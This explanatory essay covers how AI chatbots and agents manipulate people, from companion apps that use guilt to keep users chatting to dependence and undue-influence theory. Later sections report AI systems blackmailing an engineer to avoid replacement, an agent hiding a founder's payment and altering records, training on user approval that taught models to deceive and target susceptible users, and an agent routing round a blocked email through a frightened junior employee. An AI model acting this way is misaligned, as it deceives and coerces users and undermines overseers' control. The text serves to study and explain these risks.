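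To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each reply's effect each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on messages, words and time. Anger explained part of the effect of all five replies on messages and words, but not on time. Angry people wrote back to tell Jessie off and then left. After the arm-grabbing reply, for example, one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

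Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The needy plea seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would say next, which shortened their stay.

Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers randomised the replies but not people's feelings. The result for guilt depends on people's willingness to agree with statements such as "I felt like apologizing to the chatbot". Nass's students denied being polite to a computer even though their ratings suggested they had been, and some of Jessie's users may have been equally reluctant to admit guilt.

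Participants' messages to Jessie suggest that manners had some influence. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after the manipulative reply. In 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or softened their exit in some other way. Politeness was most common after "You're leaving already?" (55%) and after the needy plea (54%). One person told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another offered to come back after eight that evening, although Jessie had just grabbed them by the arm. Others were less considerate, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now" and "you're going to stop existing lol".

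Politeness and guilt are easy to confuse. Guilty people think they have done something wrong and want to make up for it, while polite people may not feel guilty but still think it rude to walk off while someone is talking. People normally take several turns to say goodbye, each waiting for the other to agree that the conversation is over. A chatbot that never agrees can keep a polite person for a few more messages, but that person was already leaving, and persuading them to buy a heart monitor would be much harder.

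The study was released in August 2025 as a preprint, before peer review, and De Freitas still cited it as a preprint in 2026. A newer summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation if they suspected the chatbot of manipulating them. Similar suspicion could lead Witte's sunbather to dismiss a warning.

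### What a needy chatbot costs the company

The last column of the table shows why a company might hesitate to use these tactics. The 1,137 people in this experiment imagined using a fictional company's app and read a single exchange. The needy plea and the arm-grabbing made them much more inclined to quit, warn others and hold the company legally liable. On these figures, pleading with new users does a company more harm than good, because it keeps them for less than half a minute longer and puts many of them off.

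People rated "One more thing" as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they were not measurably more inclined to quit, complain or blame the company. So the most effective tactic was also among the least resented, and a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

These answers are about an imaginary app, and people often put up with more than they say they would. The comparison reply had also changed to a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the plain goodbye look worse and the manipulative ones less bad by contrast.

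### Guilt may need a longer relationship

The most serious limit of the experiment is that participants had no reason to feel loyal to Jessie. If Baumeister and colleagues are right that guilt arises mainly in close relationships, a fifteen-minute chat is unlikely to produce much of it. De Freitas and colleagues expected this, writing that brief, one-time conversations might not be deep enough to produce guilt.

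Their next experiment varied the length of the conversation, but it doesn't settle the matter. The 1,160 participants talked to the chatbot for either five minutes or fifteen, and "One more thing" worked equally well after both. That makes sense for curiosity, which doesn't depend on friendship. But the experiment didn't include a guilt appeal, and fifteen minutes is too short to form a relationship.

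De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes how guilt might work on long-term users. People who are attached to a companion go to it for comfort, and when it appears to be in distress, they also want to look after it, as they would a child or a pet. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. He predicts that these appeals to guilt would keep people longer if experimenters first strengthened their attachment to the chatbot, but this is still untested. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes a tendency to make users feel protective among the traits that can do harm.

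The evidence so far comes from people's own accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of accounts relevant to teenagers, one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Most of the romances that Chen and Hiniker studied had lasted for months, and some for more than a year. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, but it kept asking whether she really did or was only using it, and she kept swearing that she did. She suspected the platform was partly nudging her to chat, but she also thought the companion might need company more than she did, since it could feel alive only while they were talking.

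A company can make money from such obligations. The woman whose companion blocked her during arguments had a limited number of free messages a day. She used them up quickly when she was trying to make peace, and then had to pay for more.

These accounts show that some long-term users feel responsible for a chatbot, which Jessie's users mostly didn't report. They can't show how common this is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know how long these people would have stayed with a less demanding companion.

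If politeness towards software fades with use, a manipulator's plea that moved someone in the first month may only annoy them by the sixth. Six of the sixteen relationships had ended by the time of the study, including that of the woman whose companion threatened suicide. She left the companion, a character that another user had based on a figure from a book, because it was possessive. The threat frightened her, and she told the researchers that she was scared to try another relationship with an AI.

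## How does dependence on a chatbot form, and what power does it give?

Someone can depend on a chatbot without feeling any loyalty to it, much as tenants can depend on a landlord they dislike. Their dependence comes from how much they would lose by falling out with it. The prospect of that loss can affect their behaviour even if nobody mentions it.

### Emerson's equation

The sociologist Richard Emerson turned this idea into a theory of power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling people powerful in general, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

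Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends on A more when B strongly wants what A provides, and less when B could easily get it elsewhere. What A provides can be anything from oil to what Emerson called "ego-support".

Power in this sense is a potential, visible only when A asks B to do something B would rather not do. Owen could talk to his assistant every night for a year without either of them testing it. This power also extends beyond the subject that gave rise to it. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. By the same reasoning, an assistant that Owen values for its company could influence how he spends his money.

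The company's dependence on Owen gives him little power over it, because losing one subscription would hardly affect its business. A companion that claims to need its user makes the relationship look more equal than it is.

### A user with friends and a user without

Suppose Martin uses the same health app as Owen and enjoys the conversations just as much. Martin also has a sister who rings on Sundays and three friends he plays cards with, while Owen has nobody else to talk to. Emerson left it to experiments to determine how desire and alternatives combine, but the simplest formula that fits his description divides desire by alternatives. The scores below are invented.

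| User | How much he values the conversations | Alternatives | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Martin | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Martin, after drifting away from two friends | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Martin, with only his sister left | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Now the assistant offers both men the heart monitor in the same words, and neither wants it. Owen has more reason to give in, because refusing could spoil the only company he has, whereas Martin can talk to his sister if he refuses and the conversations turn awkward.

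A company that wanted more power over Martin could make its assistant's conversations more valuable to him, which is difficult but benefits him. It could also reduce his alternatives, which gives him nothing. In the table, halving his alternatives raises his dependence as much as doubling the value of the conversations. Each loss also matters more than the one before. Going from four alternatives to three raises his dependence by less than a point, but going from two to one raises it by four. Those amounts depend on the formula, but under any formula that fits Emerson's description, Martin's dependence would rise as he lost friends.

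### Isolation without a threat

The assistant can't stop Martin's sister from ringing, but it can influence what he believes about her, and he acts on those beliefs. If he mentions that she sounded impatient on Sunday, the assistant might reply that she often seems too busy for him. After a few months of such remarks, he may stop answering her calls, even if the assistant never threatens him and every remark is true. People who deal with elder abuse call this relationship poisoning.

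Martin's sister is also the person most likely to tell him that the monitor is overpriced. If he loses touch with her, he loses both a source of comfort and a second opinion.

He could also rely on his own judgement instead of the assistant. If the assistant keeps reminding him of bad decisions he has told it about, he may start asking it about things he used to decide for himself. Again, nobody has threatened him, and he may feel he is getting good advice.

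Criticising someone's friends isn't always manipulative. An honest assistant might tell a woman that a partner who controls her money and reads her messages is dangerous, and she might leave him because of it. This isn't manipulation because she can check the reasons, and an honest assistant would also encourage her to talk to other people. It is a bad sign if every criticism of a friend ends with an invitation to confide in the assistant.

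Emerson also wrote that the weaker party in an unbalanced relationship may respond by changing their values so that giving in hurts less, which he called cost reduction. Owen, who has always thought health gadgets a waste of money, might decide they are sensible after all. That would spare him an uncomfortable refusal but leave him just as dependent when the next offer came. To change the balance, he would have to care less about the conversations, find companionship elsewhere, become more valuable to the company, or join with other users so that the company could not simply replace him.

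### Comfort, convenience and truth

A chatbot can gain different kinds of power over people depending on what they rely on it for. Emotional dependence is reliance on it for comfort, affection or company. Practical dependence is reliance on it to get things done, such as writing letters or keeping track of medicines. Epistemic dependence is reliance on it to find out what is true.

Practical dependence is probably the easiest to escape, because a rival product can usually do the same tasks. Switching is harder if the old system holds years of records that the user can't take along. Emotional dependence is harder to transfer. A new chatbot may respond just as kindly, but it has no record of what the user went through last winter, and the user may not want a replacement.

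Emerson's definition of power as the ability to overcome resistance fits epistemic dependence poorly. If Owen relies on the assistant to tell him whether his chest pain is serious, he may not resist its answer, because he has no grounds for doubting it. A company could exploit this without withholding anything from him.

Everybody relies on others for most of what they know, and distrusting every doctor would be foolish. Reliance becomes dangerous when a person depends on a single source for both a claim and the means of checking it. When Owen's assistant tells him that nobody else knows his heart as it does, it gives him a reason not to check its claims with anyone else.

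### How reliance grows

Dependence often begins with a real need. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users of companion apps, who often turned to the apps when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. Their reliance then deepened gradually, in stages like those of a human relationship. Dependence can also begin with ordinary work. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many people who start using a general assistant for practical tasks turn to it for emotional support within a few days.

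Many users say that companion chatbots make them feel less alone, and PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a study that supports them. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts about Replika in which some people preferred it to real friends because it listened and didn't judge them. Some of the posts were alarming, though. When one user asked Replika whether they should cut themselves with a razor, it said they should.

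The same features may cause both the relief and the dependence. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a study in which 21 Replika users praised their AI friends for easing loneliness and always being available, but also said that they could become addictive. In a follow-up survey, people who relied on these apps too much tended to be lonelier and more afraid of being judged, and to feel that the relationship did them more good. The last finding fits Emerson's view that people depend more on things they value more.

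Loneliness seems to come before dependence on a chatbot in at least some cases. A Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, according to the news site DIGIT. This makes it hard to tell how chatbots affect people, since many of their most devoted users were already isolated.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who took up companion chatbots with similar users who didn't, then compared how each group's language changed. The companion users wrote more about relationships and expressed grief more openly, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can only account for differences that show up in the data, so it could miss a recent divorce that led someone both to download Replika and to become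 more depressed.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two large studies of ChatGPT and its users' emotional lives. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes the first, which examined how people were already using the product. The researchers used an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores text, to analyze more than 3 million conversations without any human reading them. It looked for emotional cues, such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name.

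Emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small share of users. The researchers followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Even in this group, most people almost never triggered most of the labels for emotional cues. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

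Among heavy ChatGPT users with at least 14 days of activity, emotional use mostly stayed flat or declined over time, though it rose for a minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to these changes, because they knew nothing about what else was happening in people's lives.

In a survey of 4,076 users, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more upset when its voice or personality changed. Both responses were uncommon or mild enough that an average across all users would hide them.

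In the second study, a randomised trial, researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to use text, a warm, engaging voice, or a more distant, professional one. They also assigned each person to talk about personal topics (such as a treasured memory), impersonal topics (such as how to budget), or anything they liked. This made nine groups, with an average of 109 people in each among the 981 who finished.

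Questionnaires measured people's loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects. Early reports of the trial had described several differences between the groups, for example that people who used a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the researchers had adjusted for time spent.

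Adjusting for time spent is risky because participants chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them to groups. Suppose the engaging voice leads lonely people to stay longer. Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time then means comparing lonelier people in one group with less lonely people in another, which undoes the benefit of randomising.

More consistently, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The heaviest users socialised less by the end of the study and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, so long conversations may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have wanted longer conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also reports that people who got attached more easily,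 or who saw the chatbot as a possible friend, were more likely to do badly, but it doesn't claim these traits were the cause.

Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. The study cannot establish whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT. More than 60% of those recruited did not finish, and the people who stayed may have been unusual. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week, so they would have missed any that formed in the first few days.

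The lack of a difference between the groups doesn't rule out an effect of chatbot design either. Using a somewhat warmer ChatGPT for a few minutes a day is a mild test compared with using a companion app that someone has chosen and named. Longer studies would help, but RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review of 17 longitudinal studies of AI companionship, few of which tracked how people changed during the study.

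### Grief after an update

Companies change their chatbots without asking users, which lets researchers study how people react when they suddenly lose something they relied on. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model it replaced. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study of both events by De Freitas and colleagues, who examined 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products.

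Between the 30 days before each update and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. People wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

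Users didn't choose when the updates happened, so this is better evidence of cause than the trial's link between time spent and dependence. But it is poor evidence of how common such grief is, because people who post on a Replika forum probably care about it more than most users, and upset people have more reason to post. The researchers also measured only what people wrote, and someone who writes "I can't cope" may not be ill.

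De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that even before the updates, active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, studied companion communities and found that people's reactions to the loss depended on whether they thought the change was final, how human the companion seemed to them, and whom or what they held responsible.

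After the updates, users could try the last of Emerson's remedies, which is to act together. So many complained that both companies partly backed down, which a single user could not have achieved. Replika restored the old version for existing customers, and OpenAI returned the previous model to paying ones.

### Attachment or addiction?

HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* lists four signs of attachment as psychologists define it: wanting to stay close to someone, being distressed at losing them, going to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas argues that people show all four with AI companions. The evidence for distress is good, at least among people who post about it. The evidence for closeness includes a study of just 14 Replika users, who made the app part of their lunch breaks and bedtime routines.

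The fourth sign, which would make the relationship healthy, is the hardest to establish because it concerns what people do away from the chatbot. A chatbot does someone good if it gives them the confidence to go to a party, but it may leave them more dependent if it gives them a reason to stay at home.

The case for addiction relies on some of the same reactions. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the distress after Replika's update to withdrawal, but says it may not be clinically diagnosable. Distress at a loss isn't necessarily withdrawal, since people also grieve for dead friends. Neuroscience News reports a study that examined hundreds of users' own accounts of their experiences and found the standard components of behavioural addiction, including damage to work or relationships and failed attempts to quit. Failed attempts to quit are better evidence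 of addiction, though accounts from people who think they have a problem can't show how many users have one.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, and researchers have borrowed criteria from gaming and internet use. Those criteria can make ordinary enthusiasm look like illness. They may also miss the less obvious problem of a person who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day and does whatever it recommends.

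Survey results depend heavily on the questions asked. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, but those researchers used their own questionnaire, and light dependence might be no more than a habit. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of companion apps, in which only 15% logged on every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

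It is too early to conclude from this evidence that chatbots cause a distinct addiction, or that most people who like a companion chatbot are attached to it as they would be to a parent or partner. Emerson's theory doesn't depend on either claim, because it requires only that people value something they can't easily get elsewhere, which is clearly true of some users.

### Does dependence make people easier to steer?

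People who depend on chatbots may be easier to influence as a result, but evidence of dependence alone does not show this. Emerson's theory implies that they should be, and so does the experience of people who work with victims of elder abuse, whose abuser is often the person who does their shopping and keeps them company. Lindahl reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are concerned that a growing attachment could make people more susceptible to harmful suggestions, but presents this only as a possibility.

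Neither the OpenAI and MIT trial nor the study of updates can settle the matter. The trial didn't measure whether people took ChatGPT's advice. The users in the update study were angry about losing their companions, which shows how much they valued them, but the companions hadn't asked them to do anything. If anything, their anger suggests that dependent people can be very alert to changes in what they depend on. A companion's most devoted users might feel it had been replaced if it suddenly began selling heart monitors.

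A direct test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot for several weeks and others to first use it on the last day. The chatbot would then give everyone the same recommendations, some good and some bad. If the first group followed more of the bad ones, the relationship would have made them easier to mislead. If they followed more of the good ones but no more of the bad, the more likely explanation is that they had learned when to trust it.

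### Undue influence

Courts have long decided cases in which someone gave money to a person they relied on. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. The doctrine goes back at least to 1617, when Francis Bacon, as head of England's Court of Chancery, ruled against a woman who had taken advantage of an old man's weakness.

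The English case *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows that undue influence does not require threats. A woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave nearly all her property to its superior. The sisterhood's rules required obedience and forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. Nobody had tricked her, and the superior had kept none of the money. The Court of Appeal still held that the gifts were open to challenge, because she had made them without independent advice and under the influence of someone she was bound to obey. She lost only because she had waited about six years after leaving to ask for the money back.

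In English law, a person who wants to cancel a transaction can often succeed without proving exactly what the other party said or did. They need only show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, and that the transaction was odd enough to need explaining. The other party must then show that the person decided freely. The law automatically treats some relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or solicitor and client, as relationships of trust. Many American states have a similar rule for wills.

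The stronger party usually defends such a transaction by showing that the weaker party had independent advice, which in Emerson's terms is an alternative to the person they depended on. The rule also suits influence that takes place in private over months, where the victim may be the only witness and may still be fond of the person responsible.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to chatbots. A program can't own property, so a court would have to treat the company as the party Owen trusted, and the company would probably argue that it had only sold him an app. Owen may also have told the assistant things he has told nobody else, but buying a heart monitor at the normal price needs no explanation when he has chest pain. The doctrine might help him if he had signed over his savings, but it would do little about a company that used the same trust to sell something small to many lonely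 people.

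## Why would an AI system manipulate people?

A company that sells heart monitors can make money by exploiting Owen's trust. Its assistant has no use for the money, but it might manipulate him because somebody told it to, because its training rewarded manipulation, or because he stood in the way of a goal it was pursuing. The cause affects how easy the behaviour is to stop. A company can quickly delete a bad instruction, but it may not know about a tendency its model learned in training.

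### Because someone asked

The system prompt instructed Owen's assistant to sell monitors. It didn't have to include instructions to use fear or friendship, because models train on human writing that includes plenty of sales talk, and they can come up with tactics once they have a goal. Fraudsters ask for manipulation more directly. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the models don't refuse reliably.

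*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such requests when they work as agents in simulated companies. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. In one simulation, a company director asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to help her win over a fellow board member before a vote on an executive's pay. Gemini began with a reasonable briefing. When she then asked for confidential material about him, it found a restricted personnel file about his past relationship with a subordinate. It drafted a message that would look harmless to others but that he would recognise as a threat, and told the director she could deny having meant it as one.

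That message is coercion. It hides the threat from witnesses, but it works only if the board member understands what will happen to him if he votes the wrong way.

In another simulation, the founder of a failed startup had an agent tell investors how much money was left to share out. The figure was too low because it subtracted $35,000 he had paid himself. When an investor asked about the gap, GPT-5.5 wrote a friendly reply that falsely blamed ordinary closing costs. The founder later asked the agent to tidy up the company's records. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered them in a way that could hide evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models.

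In the run described in most detail, GPT-5.5 never mentioned fraud in its reasoning. In another run of the same scenario, it spotted the problem and refused to send the notice. Safety training is therefore of limited use when a request doesn't look harmful, and an instruction to sell heart monitors looks much more innocent than one to hide a payment.

A transcript alone often can't show whether anyone gave an instruction, as with the companion apps that begged users to stay.

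### Because training rewarded it

Developers often refine a model with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score highly more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, from another model, or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users' ratings cost nothing and show what real customers like, so companies have good reasons to use them. But a user may like a reply because it explains something clearly, because it flatters him, or because it contains a lie he can't check, and training encourages all three if they get the same rating.

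Training on engagement, such as the number of messages people send, has a similar flaw. A system rewarded for messages would have a strong incentive to use the "one more thing" line that kept people talking to Jessie. It might also learn to grab users by the arm, because their angry replies would earn reward too.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of training a model on user approval. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. They trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

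The researchers tried this in four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds. In a therapy setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions. When users were unsure whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers concede that this last setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoyed the risky choice and then rated the model more highly.

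In the remaining setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model often claimed the booking had gone through, which is deception. Sometimes it suggested the trip might be a bad idea, for instance because of the weather. That is manipulation even if the forecast was poor, because the model raised the weather only to avoid admitting it had failed.

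Many real users would give a chatbot a low rating for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The background information about these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and sensible advice to everybody else. It still did this when the researchers no longer told it that the 2% were gullible.

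### Why targeting pays

A calculation with invented ratings shows why training can produce this result. Suppose an honest reply receives an average rating of 0.7 from everyone, while a manipulative reply receives 0.9 from the 2% of users who are susceptible to it and 0.3 from the rest. The table shows what the model would receive from 1,000 users under each of three policies.

| Policy | From 20 susceptible users | From 980 other users | Average per user |
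|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 14 | 686 | 0.700 |
| Manipulates everyone | 18 | 294 | 0.312 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible | 18 | 686 | 0.704 |

Manipulating every user earns such low ratings that training would soon discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users raises the average rating slightly above what honesty earns, from 0.700 to 0.704, and a company watching that average would probably see no cause for concern. But reinforcement learning can adjust the model's replies to each kind of user separately, and susceptible users rate the manipulative reply 0.2 higher than the honest one.

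The model also has to identify these users accurately. Manipulating all 20 of them gains it 4 points in total, but it loses 0.4 points for each other user it manipulates by mistake. Ten mistakes, about 1% of the other 980 users, would cancel the gain. With more than ten, the model would score higher by being honest with everyone.

Manipulating an individual user is worthwhile only if the chance that he is susceptible is more than two in three. Only one user in fifty is susceptible, so the system would need strong evidence. A remark that every susceptible user makes would be enough only if fewer than about one in 98 other users made it. One lonely message at midnight wouldn't be enough, but a year of conversations like Owen's might be.

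Suppose a less obvious manipulative reply still scored 0.9 with susceptible users but 0.6 with the others, because most of them barely noticed the manipulation. Each time the model mistakenly manipulated someone who wasn't susceptible, it would lose only 0.1, so it could make 40 such mistakes before honesty scored better. Training should therefore favour manipulation that people who are not susceptible hardly mind.

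### Fixes that hid the problem

In one of two attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored no worse for sycophancy or toxic language than the original.

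The other fix was to have an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, which the judge was less likely to catch.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But the finding suggests that asking a model why it said something would be a poor way to detect manipulation.

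These experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to pick out particular users without anyone intending it, but they are now dated. Llama 3 8B was small even in 2024, and although the researchers got similar results with other models, the largest was still far less capable than the systems people use today. The conversations lasted only a turn or two, and the simulated users did whatever their prompts implied. The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are susceptible.

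### The GPT-4o rollback

Six months after the study appeared, a similar reward contributed to a problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The update made the model noticeably more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

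OpenAI realised by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

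OpenAI had tested the model before release, but not for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured whether users were pleased, and the model had become too eager to please them.

Everyone could see this flattery, which probably helped OpenAI catch it within days. Flattery aimed only at the most susceptible 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been harder to notice, even though it would have reached ten million people. The incentive remains, since there is evidence that users of another assistant rate some potentially harmful conversations more highly than ordinary ones.

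Sycophancy isn't always manipulation. A model that agrees with a user's wrong date for a battle misinforms him but doesn't impair his reasoning. It does impair an angry man's reasoning if it keeps telling him he is right to be furious until he can't consider his brother's side of the story. On Klenk's account, both replies could be manipulative, for the same reason as the praise for Owen's poems.

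### Because a person is in the way

A system could also manipulate people without anyone having requested or rewarded it. If a person can block the system's goal, it could try to change that person's mind, and honest arguments may not work. The MACHIAVELLI tests measure this kind of behaviour in text-based games, but the best-known examples come from a simulated office.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the office simulations in 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the set-up. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider long-term consequences and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer.

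Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulations of this kind. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Blackmail is coercion. Like the warning about Helen's eyelid, it works through fear, but the engineer isn't mistaken about the danger.

These figures are out of date for Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. A technical account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the original behaviour mostly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation with emails and a looming shutdown, treated the prompt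 as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems tend to in science fiction.

Two of their results support this explanation. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, as though its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AI systems behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

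The researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 scenarios in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. This reduced misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%, a smaller drop than they expected. When the examples also explained why resisting was right, the rate fell to about 3%. Training Claude to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with much less data.

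A good test score can be misleading, as it was in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on suspecting that the situation wasn't real.

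### A reluctant whistleblower

The summer 2026 simulations also include a less obvious kind of pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and found files suggesting the company was about to exaggerate how well a new model resisted misuse. Atlas reported this to the team and then to the company's leaders, who said they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this at first. Then the company released the model, the employee leading the evaluation resigned, and the files disappeared from the shared drive.

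Atlas tried to email outside reviewers, but the system blocked the message. It turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who could post in a channel shared with other companies. Jenny was afraid of losing her career and being sued. Atlas told her several times that she didn't have to do anything. It also gave her the evidence, told her that other laboratories were praising the false result, warned that the remaining files might soon be gone, and thanked her for not walking away. It told her she "wouldn't be alone" if she decided to act. Eventually it helped her word a post that looked like an ordinary technical question, and she posted it.

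This is harder to classify than blackmail. Within the story, Atlas's concern was legitimate, Jenny could examine the evidence, and she had approached Atlas more than once herself, so that part is rational persuasion. But the appeals to urgency and gratitude also put pressure on someone who was already frightened, and they would count as manipulative cues if a salesman used them. Lynch and colleagues read the model's reasoning and saw moral conflict, not calculated manipulation. The disguised post is more clearly manipulative because it deceived its readers about why Jenny was asking.

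Another model played Jenny and her colleagues and was instructed never to suggest leaking anything, so the idea of working through her came from Atlas. Lynch and colleagues found similar behaviour in some runs with other models but couldn't measure how common it was. They had no reliable automated judge for it, because most of the steps look reasonable individually.

### The software maintainer

In July 2026 an agent tried this kind of manipulation on real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cyber-security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had open access to the internet, and the institute had switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable.

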